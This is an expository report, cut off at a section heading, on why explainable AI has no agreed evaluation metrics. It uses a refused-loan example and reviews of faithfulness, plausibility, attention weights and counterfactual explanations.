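# Why explainable AI has no agreed evaluation metrics

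## What explainable AI is and what a formalised metric would be

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops methods for explaining machine-learning models or their outputs to people. Interest in it rose with deep learning. A neural network with millions of learned parameters can predict very well even though nobody, including its builders, can tell from those parameters why it gave one answer rather than another. Developers want explanations so they can find a model's faults, and people affected by a model's output want to know the reasons for it.

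Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that a human can understand. Reasoning is how the model got from a particular input to its output, functioning is what goes on inside it, and behaviour is how its outputs vary with its inputs, which an outsider can study without seeing inside the model. The "and/or" means that an account of any one of these is an explanation.

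### One refused loan, several explanations

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network takes four facts about an applicant (income, existing debt, missed payments, years in the current job) and estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if that probability is at least 0.60. One applicant, with €14,000 of debt and one missed payment, gets 0.46, so the bank refuses her.

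The explanandum, the thing to be explained, is here a single output. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the whole model, such as how it treats debt across all applicants, global. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) also uses a rejected loan application as its example of a local explanation. Different XAI methods produce quite different explanations even for this one refusal.

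A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. If the average applicant at this bank scores 0.64 and this applicant scores 0.46, an attribution might divide the difference of −0.18 into −0.12 for debt, −0.07 for the missed payment, −0.02 for a short time in the job and +0.03 for income.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, with €9,000 of debt instead of €14,000, the applicant would have scored 0.61 and got the loan.

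An example-based explanation sets her application beside past ones, such as those of three earlier borrowers with very similar files, two of whom defaulted.

An account of the model's internals describes what happened between input and output. For example, a group of units in a middle layer might respond to something like a tight household budget, and their strong activity for this applicant might have lowered her score.

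Other researchers classify explanations slightly differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a large review of evaluation metrics, groups counterfactuals and typical past cases together as example explanations. It uses "concept explanations" for accounts built from human-readable patterns inside the model, like the stretched budget. It also adds explanations in natural language and surrogates, which are small readable models, such as decision trees, that imitate the opaque one. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations by output format into 14 categories, of which feature importance was the most common in the papers they read. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them after training, for a model not designed to be readable. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short scoring sheet.

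All four accounts of the refusal can be correct at once, but they are not interchangeable. The applicant can act on the counterfactual, but a lawyer who suspects that the bank discriminates can do very little with it and needs to know how the network treats many applicants. Which explanation is best therefore depends on who it is for and what purpose it serves. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that the right metrics also depend on the explanation's role and audience.

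### Why accuracy has a score and an explanation does not

The bank can score the accuracy of its network because labels exist. It has thousands of closed loans and knows for each whether the borrower repaid. It keeps some of them out of training, runs the network on those, and counts how often the prediction matches the record. (Even here there is a hole. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the count covers only those it lent to. But everybody agrees on what the missing label would be: repaid or not.)

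No closed file contains the correct explanation of the 0.46. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a ground truth, a known correct explanation to score others against, would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. That reasoning is what the bank wanted explained.

Checking whether an explanation seems sensible doesn't establish whether it is correct. Suppose the network also takes the applicant's postcode, and the attribution gives the postcode most of the weight. A loan officer will find that odd, but can't tell from the explanation whether the network is bad because it relies on the postcode, or the network is fine and the attribution method went wrong. A wrong explanation that seems sensible is probably more dangerous, since a reassuring list of debts and missed payments may accompany a network that in fact relies on postcodes. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness,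 which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. Both reviews warn against judging either by the other.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give a further reason why the scoring is hard. They argue that people need explanations when they haven't fully formalised the problem. The bank wants a fair lending model, but it cannot list every form of unfairness in advance and test for each one, so it asks to see the model's reasons instead. There is little need for reasons where the criteria are complete, or where long use has shown that a system works (they mention postal code sorting). If they are right, the demand for explanations is strongest where there is no complete scoring rule for the model, and whoever designs a metric for the explanations faces part of the same problem. One can still test whether lawyers catch more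 discriminatory refusals with an explanation than without, but the measurement has to start from somebody's purpose, because the model and its data don't supply one.

### From a property to a formalised metric

A property is a quality that an explanation should have, such as faithfulness, or stability under small changes to the input. A metric is a procedure that turns a property into a number. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, stress that there is no unique or exact way to derive a metric from a property, so several metrics can target the same property and lead to different conclusions.

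Compactness is a simple example. People can hold only so much in mind, so an explanation should be short, and the usual metric counts its parts. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed some version of this count. For the refused loan, the attribution has four parts and the counterfactual has one. The example-based explanation has three parts if each past borrower counts as one, or twelve if each of the four facts about each borrower counts separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised this difficulty in 2017, asking how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (representative past cases), since a prototype can contain much more information than a feature. They also expected that domain experts might sometimes prefer a somewhat larger explanation that confirms facts they know. The count is therefore easy to produce, but it remains unclear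 whether a lower one is better.

In this report, a metric is formalised if it has a declared target property, a fixed procedure, evidence of validity, and a way to interpret its scores. The loan model's accuracy roughly meets all four criteria, while the size of an explanation meets one fully and another in part.

| Requirement | Accuracy of the loan model | Size of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
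| Declared target | Share of borrowers whose repayment the network predicts correctly | Compactness |
| Fixed procedure | Count the matches on loans kept out of training | Count the parts, with no common rule for what is one part |
| Evidence of validity | The bank can compare the score with later results on new borrowers | Needs experiments on whether shorter explanations serve the user's task better |
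| A way to read the score | Compare with a rule that predicts "repays" every time, and with the cost of a bad loan | A lower count means a shorter explanation, with no agreed cut-off |

These requirements roughly match the problems seen in practice. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of XAI metrics from 2021 to 2025 and found five recurring problems, which they want a standard documentation card to fix. Researchers introduce metrics without saying which property they are meant to measure. They report results without the context in which those results hold. Some never supply an implementation, so another team cannot be sure it is running the same procedure. Few test how sensitive a new metric is to its own settings. When two metrics disagree, researchers rarely acknowledge it, let alone interpret it.

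Of the requirements, evidence of validity takes the most work. The evidence has to show that the score follows the target property, and preferably that the score predicts something outside the metric, such as whether a loan officer spots a wrong refusal. A high score is poor evidence if the explanation was designed to achieve it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this concern about counterfactual methods, many of which search for a change that is small and realistic. Scoring the result on those same properties then mostly confirms that the search worked.

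The last requirement is a way to interpret the score, and Dembinsky and colleagues report that few metrics come with a threshold or benchmark for a "good" explanation. In the meantime, they advise practitioners to compare against random or naive explanations, since it is generally known whether a higher or lower score is better. A bank can learn from this comparison whether its explanations are better than random or naive ones, but not whether they are good enough to send to applicants. Hoffman and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that they had discussed measurement, not metrics, because the numbers on which people base decisions do not follow directly from the concept or from its measure. "Metrics come from policy," they wrote. If so, better experiments alone will never produce a threshold, and a bank, a regulator or a standards body has to decide what score is good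 enough.

### Three levels of evaluation

Where could the evidence come from? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, and most later work has adopted their terms.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing their real task. For the loan model, an experimenter could give lawyers a set of actual refusals with the explanations attached and count how many discriminatory ones they identify. Doshi-Velez and Kim insist on a demanding baseline, which is how well people do the same task with explanations written by other humans. They consider this level of evaluation hard and costly, but think it gives strong evidence because it tests what the system was built to do.

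Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants can replace lawyers, which makes the pool larger and cheaper. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three designs. In the first, participants choose the better of two explanations. In the second, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the third, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The first design mainly measures preference, while the other two test whether participants understand the model.

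Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal quantity, such as the number of parts in an explanation, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. This kind of evaluation later became popular, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it only under certain conditions. They think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, and otherwise when a method is still immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

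Nauta and colleagues collect objections to putting people at the top of this ladder. User studies are expensive, and their results are rarely reproducible or even comparable. Small changes in settings can generate thousands of different explanations, more than any group of participants could judge. The more serious objection is that participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expected, so plausible explanations may score better than ones that are faithful to what the network does. That seems right for studies of which explanations participants prefer. It has less force against a study that measures whether lawyers found the discriminatory refusals, since a pleasant but false explanation should make them do worse, at least if the task is hard enough for the explanation to matter.

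Results from real tasks are supposed to guide the choice of simplified tasks, and results from both are supposed to guide the choice of proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed these links between the levels as open problems. To establish them, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell holds one method's performance on one task. They acknowledged that filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. They called for public repositories of such tasks, and one of their two examples was a collection of loan discrimination cases in which the system's output has to assist a lawyer.

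### Hundreds of metrics

Researchers have proposed many metrics for explainable AI but have not agreed on which to use. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a functionally grounded metric or a variant of one. These papers contain more than 400 metrics, many of which differ only in their settings or dataset. The reviewers merged metrics that work alike into 41 groups and sorted the groups under seven properties.

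The merging reduces the count by a factor of ten, so the figure of 400 does not represent 400 rival ideas. Eighteen of the 41 remaining groups directly target faithfulness, which suggests that researchers agree it matters but disagree about how to measure it. The groups vary widely in size. The largest, tests against datasets with a supposedly known answer, has 119 publications, while the median group has five and eight groups have one each. These are counts of proposals, since the reviewers left out papers that only applied an existing metric, so a group with a single publication may still have many users. The reviewers also did not run the metrics against each other, so their review does not show which ones agree in practice.

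Nauta and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate new explainable AI methods. They searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers and a user study in only 22%. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers.

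To sort the evaluations, they distilled twelve properties from earlier writing. Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness (their word for faithfulness), completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (why this outcome and not another), and how complex the features in the explanation are. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation. Context, coherence (their word for plausibility) and controllability concern the user. Most papers with a quantitative evaluation covered only one or two of these properties, and the 73 papers that covered exactly one often chose coherence. So when a paper went beyond anecdote to a single measure, it often measured agreement with human expectations without testing whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

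This evidence is dated. Over the period it covers, the share of purely anecdotal papers fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, so a count of today's papers might well look better. There is less sign of improvement in user studies, whose share stayed near 20% throughout. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* and still judged evaluation too technical and too little focused on users. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes functionally-grounded evaluation as dominant in the literature, though its view that researchers neglect user studies rests partly on older reviews.

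The number of proposed properties has also grown. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven and Nauta and colleagues twelve, while *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) sorts its studies with a framework of 30. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth found nearly 250 in 160 publications, according to *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a spring 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Speith presented the count as preliminary and noted that many of the terms overlap or are synonyms, so the number of distinct properties must be much smaller. But readers have no easy way to tell which terms duplicate each other.

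*Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI* (Pawlicki, Pawlicka and colleagues, 2024) identified close to a hundred metrics. It found that several papers used the same name for different measures, and that papers measuring the same property gave it different names. Gipiškis and Kurasova consider it the most extensive documentation of this confusion. Pawlicki and colleagues also tried out XAI techniques and metrics on cybersecurity models and concluded that many of the metrics are ineffective.

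The two big reviews use "fidelity" differently. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for the property of reflecting the model's true reasoning, while Nauta and colleagues use it for a metric of how often the explanation and the model give the same output for the same input, which they classify under completeness, not correctness. A decision tree that imitates the bank's network could score 99% on that metric while reaching its answers in a different way. A bank that read "fidelity: 99%" in a supplier's brochure would need to know which definition the supplier was using.

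Even within feature attribution, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats faithfulness, stability, sanity checks and human usefulness as different quantities and does not assume that any one of them covers the rest. It is reasonable to measure them separately, as engineers do with a car's weight, speed and fuel consumption. But XAI researchers often don't state which quantity a score is meant to measure, and they seldom show that the score measures it well.

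### The argument to be tested

People who work on the subject usually name two causes for this state of affairs, and one can set them out as an argument against the possibility of a formalised metric:

1. Researchers do not agree on what an explanation is. Without an agreed definition there is no agreed target for a metric.
2. Few documented cases exist, a documented case being a public record of an explanation method in real use that states the users, the task, the method, the comparison and the outcome. Without such cases there is no outside check on a metric's scores.
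3. A formalised metric needs both a target and an outside check. So no metric can be formalised.

Each cause has support in the literature. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research should settle its foundations before adding more methods, holds that nobody can meaningfully assess an explanation without first defining its purpose and required properties. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, suggest that existing metrics correspond to different theories of what explaining is, as one would expect if the disagreement over definitions carried over into the measurements. On documentation, Doshi-Velez and Kim called for repositories of real tasks to provide the missing outside check. About 16 of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues examined involved domain experts, which indicates that such checks were scarce by 2020.

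Both numbered premises, and the step from them to the conclusion, need testing, though. The premise about definitions conflates a declared target with an agreed one. A bank could declare "the share of discriminatory refusals that a lawyer catches" as its target and measure that, while everyone else still disputes what an explanation is. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that researchers on fairness and privacy formalised their criteria, and that rigorous work followed.

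The premise about cases assumes that only real deployments can provide the check. Laboratory experiments with people might provide part of it, as might artificial models whose inner workings the experimenter knows in advance. How much they can provide is an empirical question.

The argument also does not address two of the four requirements. Even if researchers agreed on one definition and had a full archive of documented deployments, two teams could still run the same metric with different settings and get different numbers, and somebody would still have to decide what score is good enough for a letter to a refused applicant.

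## The disagreement over what an explanation is

Researchers disagree about what an explanation is, and at least five answers are in use. The definition from Nauta and colleagues, with its "and/or", is broad enough to cover most of them, so it can't be used to choose between them when they conflict.

### Five answers

Many engineers want a true account of what the model computed. Stumpf and colleagues call this quality fidelity and define it as the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making process, regardless of what anyone makes of it. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give a reason for this strictness. Infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, and infinitely many explanations likewise fit a single decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation introspective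 if its information comes from that process, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from an observer who watched the model from outside. A printout of every weight and activation in the bank's network would be introspective, but Sheh and Monteath concede that such printouts help nobody except on the most trivial problems.

In interventionist accounts in philosophy, of which James Woodward's is probably the best known, one thing causes another if, roughly, changing the first while holding other relevant factors fixed would change the second. Explaining an outcome means identifying the factors it depended on and describing how it would have differed if they had changed. This is unusually easy to check for a computer model, since anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. But many factors made a difference to the refusal, including the applicant's debt, the bank's threshold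 of 0.60 and the old loans in the training data, and someone still has to choose which to mention.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that what counts as an explanation depends on the question. He surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people ask why P happened rather than Q, not just what caused P. Q, called the foil, is what they expected instead. People often leave the foil unstated, so "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it, and each question has a different answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the survey, argues that this helps engineers, because answering a contrastive question only requires understanding the difference between two cases, so they can give a complete answer without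 knowing all the causes. Miller also holds that explanations are social, which *Semantics and explanation* (2020) summarises as fitting them to what the listener can be expected to understand.

Other researchers judge an explanation by its effect on the person who receives it. Simone Stumpf, in a talk recorded by Stumpf and colleagues, recalled that the original vision of XAI in 2016 was to increase a user's understanding and lead to appropriate trust. *Position* holds that explanations are valuable only if people can understand them and act on them. That is a claim about value, but if it is used as a definition, a false statement can count as an explanation. Sheh and Monteath accept this for a service robot whose owner asks about a surprising action. They think an explanation that the owner will understand or accept may be better than a true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the owner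 is likely to see.

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI gave another answer at the same Dagstuhl seminar. He defines explanations as "constructions to convey a well-founded argument about why a conclusion is valid", and says that they need not reflect what the model did. His group has a language model write an argument for its answer, then asks the model whether each fact is true and each inference is valid. If the model confirms them all, Clark calls the explanation "faithful". He means that the argument matches the model's responses to these questions, which is weaker than showing that the model used the argument to reach its answer. He proposes four tests: whether the facts are correct, whether the reasoning is accurate, whether the user can follow the explanation, and whether it helps the user predict the model's other answers. An evaluator could apply the first two tests without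 looking inside the model.

The refused loan shows where these answers differ. Suppose the applicant's brother has the same income, has been in his job for the same time, and has also missed one payment. The brother owes only €5,000, and he got the loan.

| What an explanation is | A statement that qualifies | Where the same statement fails |
|---|---|---|
| A true account of the computation | "Unit 212 in the second layer had an activation of 3.1, unit 213 had 0.4", and so on for every unit | As a source of understanding: neither she nor her lawyer learns anything from it |
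| The causes that made a difference | "Without the missed payment you would have scored 0.53 instead of 0.46." | As an answer to "why me and not my brother?": he missed a payment too |
| An answer to "why this rather than that?" | "You owe €14,000 and your brother owes €5,000." | As an account of the computation: networks that work in quite different ways would treat the two of them like this |
| Whatever produces understanding or supports an action | "The system checks your debt first and looks at the rest only if the debt is low." (She pays off €5,000 and gets the loan.) | As an account of the computation: the network combines all four facts at once |
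| An argument that the conclusion is valid | "Our lending rules cap total debt at €12,000, and you are above the cap." | As a cause: the network has never seen the rules, and a higher cap would leave her score at 0.46 |

The counterfactual from earlier, that she would have scored 0.61 with €9,000 of debt, does better than any statement in the table. It identifies a cause that made a difference, answers why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, and gives her something to do. It is also true of the network, though it describes only the network's behaviour, not its internal workings. Only Clark's definition clearly excludes it, because the counterfactual offers no argument that the refusal was right. The five answers therefore overlap a good deal, and researchers can work for a long time without noticing that they hold different ones.

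### Interpretable models and explained models

Researchers similarly disagree about what "interpretability" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many papers described models as interpretable without defining the term. He argued that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims were quasi-scientific. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

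Lipton found that researchers used the term "interpretability" both for transparency, meaning some grasp of how a model works, and for post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without giving that grasp. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm. A whole model is transparent if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. (Lipton calls this simulatability, but the word now commonly means how well a person can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations.) The parts are transparent if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. The training algorithm is transparent if one can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution.

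A model can have one form of transparency and lack the others. The training of a linear model is well understood, but a linear model with enough inputs is harder for a person to take in than a small neural network, even though engineers often call linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. He adds that people have none of these forms of transparency, yet they readily accept each other's explanations.

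Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, focuses on the distinction between interpretable models, which people can follow directly, and post-hoc explanations. She criticizes surrogates, post-hoc explanations in which a readable model imitates an opaque one. She argues that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

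This argument works against imitation models presented as substitutes for the whole network, but not against every explanation. An explanation can leave out most of a model without containing anything false, as the statement about €9,000 of debt does.

Rudin's example from criminal justice is harder to answer. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an imitation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule gives a reason the original model never used. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She proposes calling such imitations summaries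 of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations.

She also shows two copies of one photograph, one highlighting the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Each may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used, but neither can answer Miller's question of why the network would choose husky rather than flute.

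### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In 2019, two papers disagreed over whether attention explains a text classifier's predictions. One such classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive. It forms an internal vector $h_t$ for each word $t$. An attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier bases its output on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by weight and presented the picture as showing which words were responsible for the prediction.

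In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input) and with leave-one-out scores (how much the output changes when a word is deleted). The average correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, on Kendall's τ, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means the same ranking. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read the words in sequence, so the vector for one word also carries information about the others. In simpler models that processed each word separately, the correlations rose to between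 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing of information causes the weak correlations, since a high weight at the position of "waste" also applies to information about other words.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether a model's predictions depended on its attention weights by shuffling the weights at random, 100 times for each text. The prediction often hardly changed. The paper then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the alternative ones stressed "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights did alter the prediction for patients who had diabetes, probably because a few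 words in their records revealed the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for every text, while the rest of the network stayed as it was. That did not show that any network would learn such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network to copy the predictions of the original while moving its attention weights away, by minimising

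$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how far the two networks' predictions differ, the second measures how far their attention weights differ, and λ sets how much the second term counts. On film reviews, the second network scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights. But for a given change in predictions, training could not shift the weights as far as the search by hand had suggested.

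They added three tests. In one, they gave all words equal weight. F1 on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that attention cannot explain a prediction that doesn't need it. In another, they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It already varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

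In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the trained network and imposed them on a simpler one that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On a diabetes task, the scores in the same order were 0.753, 0.404 and 0.503. On a task about anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. So the original weights usually carried information about which words matter, and most of the alternatives carried less.

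Both papers found that a network can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. For Jain and Wallace this counts against attention, because they wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and "waste" and "was" can't both be. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one does not make it false, and one would have to ask people whether it is plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the objection makes sense, and they think their own results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation. They conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on which kind of explanation one wants.

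Different definitions of explanation account for only part of the disagreement. Whether a network can learn the alternative weights is an empirical question, and training a network was a better way to answer it under any definition. The papers' findings were also closer than their titles suggest, since Jain and Wallace had conceded that their weights might be unlikely and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

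Later papers introduced further criteria. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) asked whether attention helps people understand the model and, after experiments with human participants, concluded that it does not. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work finding that the answer depends heavily on the language task. It also cites a finding that attention in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, follows syntactic structure, which would make it suitable for explaining a model as a whole. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods are already designed to measure the importance of inputs.

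Researchers still look at attention weights, but more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why language models sometimes ignore an instruction that begins "Do not". Average attention to those two words was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. The paper treats attention as a routing signal that doesn't directly show whether the model used the information.

### How often researchers define their aim

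*Position*, by Michal Moshkovitz and nine co-authors, including Rudin, contains two surveys that bear on the premise about definitions. The literature survey covers 2023 and 2024 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose abstracts mentioned explainability or interpretability. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers mainly about explaining machine-learning models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 selected. Researchers claimed to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability in about 11% of these papers, while 77% proposed a new method. Roughly 20% emphasised theory, but the theory typically dealt with side issues. Researchers claimed to test faithfulness in 56% of the papers, which means many of them measured a property of explanations without formally defining explanation.

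The 11% figure for formal definitions is only a rough estimate. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%). A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere between about 70% and 96%, and with 20 questions it amounts to little more than one check per question. Because formal definitions are so rare, a 12% error rate on that question could mean that the true figure is twice as high or only a small fraction of 11%. The 11% is also an average over six conferences, with rates from 7% to 16%, and one of them, ICLR 2025, falls outside the stated years. The language model only recorded what papers claimed, and the question was about mathematical definitions, so a paper with a careful verbal definition would count as having none. Smaller samples from two 2025 conferences also had low rates, with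 zero for computer vision and 4% for language processing. It seems safe to say that formal definitions are uncommon and new methods very common, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The other survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. To judge correctness, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Another 14.7% had checked nothing and assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected. The 24 users of feature attribution named 16 methods. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). Still, 76.5% said that the explanations had helped significantly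 or moderately.

The survey had few respondents, and 70.6% of them work in universities, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. They did not ask whether people could not check quality because a definition was missing, but they infer that this was at least part of the reason.

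Their appendix complicates the inference. It covers nine further respondents who had used only interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful by construction. Three of them still did not know how to check the quality of their explanations. The sample is too small to prove anything, but the answer makes sense, because someone who knows that a rule list is exactly what the model computes may still not know whether it is useful to a doctor.

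### Does a metric need an agreed definition?

Pluralists accept the disagreement but deny that it blocks measurement. They argue that different purposes call for different definitions, each of which researchers can make precise separately. Sheh and Monteath sort explanations by where the information comes from, by whether they cover only how the model used its inputs or also how training produced the model, and by whether they justify one decision or teach the user about the model in general. A post-hoc rationalisation can be enough when a service robot surprises its owner, but investigators of a self-driving car accident need the true reason. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, point out that an explanation can be correct but useless for a given task. They would test the algorithm that generates an explanation separately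 from how the system presents it to people, and they doubt that a single formula for evaluation will ever exist. Rudin likewise says that interpretability can never have a single definition, because a quality such as sparsity is useful in some fields and not in others.

Letting everyone choose a definition has drawbacks. A supplier can choose the one on which its product scores best, and Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell a rationalisation from an introspective explanation. Scores for different purposes also can't be compared, so a pluralist has to give up on a single ranking of all methods. Sorting explanations into categories also doesn't provide a way to measure them. Sheh and Monteath describe the axes on their diagram as arbitrary, and a bank could not use them to score two explanations of the same refusal.

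Counterfactual explanations are the best evidence that a precise definition is possible, and Moshkovitz and colleagues hold them up as a model for the field. If $x$ is the refused application and $f$ is the network's score, one looks for a changed application $x'$ that

$$\text{minimises } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.60,$$

where $d$ is some measure of how far apart two applications are. Nobody has to settle what an explanation is in general. Anyone with access to the network can enter the application with €9,000 of debt and see whether the score is 0.61. This type of explanation therefore has a declared target and a test that two teams can run with the same result.

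The difficulties now lie in choosing $d$. Someone has to decide whether €5,000 less debt is a larger change than two more years in the job, because the mathematics does not determine this. The nearest approved application may also be one the applicant can never submit, for instance because she would have to be younger. *Semantics and explanation* raises another problem, which is that in deep neural networks counterfactual explanations produce adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, meaningless changes that flip the output. The danger is small with four facts about an applicant, but in an image with thousands of pixels, the smallest change that switches the classification from husky to flute may be invisible.

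Even a sensible and faithful counterfactual can defeat the lender's purpose. Lipton describes how people improve their US credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which lowers their debt ratio without making them more able to repay. An explanation that recommended this would fully meet the formal objective.

Sokol and Vogt think that counterfactual methods need to be tested only for correctness and field-specific requirements, because this type of explanation "has already been thoroughly tested with humans". They cite Miller for this, but Miller reviewed how people explain things to one another. His work gives good reason to expect that the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her rather than accepted her, but it does not show that the €9,000 figure helps her understand the network better or make better choices.

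Another objection to the premise is that definitions can wait. In deep learning, engineers found architectures and training methods that worked long before anyone had a theory of them, and the theory is still incomplete. XAI researchers might likewise try many methods, keep the useful ones and work out the concepts afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss this objection and two others. One is that quick methods help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. The other is that many current methods are so flawed that building a theory on them would be a waste. They answer that neglecting foundations is shortsighted, since a good theory would keep researchers from pursuing many approaches that fail. They add that they want clear goals and evaluations that future methods can use, not theorems about today's methods.

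Their reply to the comparison with deep learning is stronger. Deep learning could do without theory because everyone could see predictions improve on the same benchmarks. XAI has no such signal of progress, so further methods are more likely to add to the confusion than to resolve it. This seems right about the field as a whole, but a shared definition is only one way to get a signal. Deep learning researchers used labelled photographs without ever agreeing on what it is to recognise a dog. XAI researchers could likewise count the discriminatory refusals that lawyers catch, whichever of the five definitions they prefer.

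## Tests of whether an explanation is true to the model

The strictest of these definitions requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it is a true account of what the model computed. Even if researchers agreed on this definition, they would still need a way to measure faithfulness. Several procedures exist, and none needs human participants, but they can contradict one another even on a function with two inputs.

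### Faithfulness and plausibility

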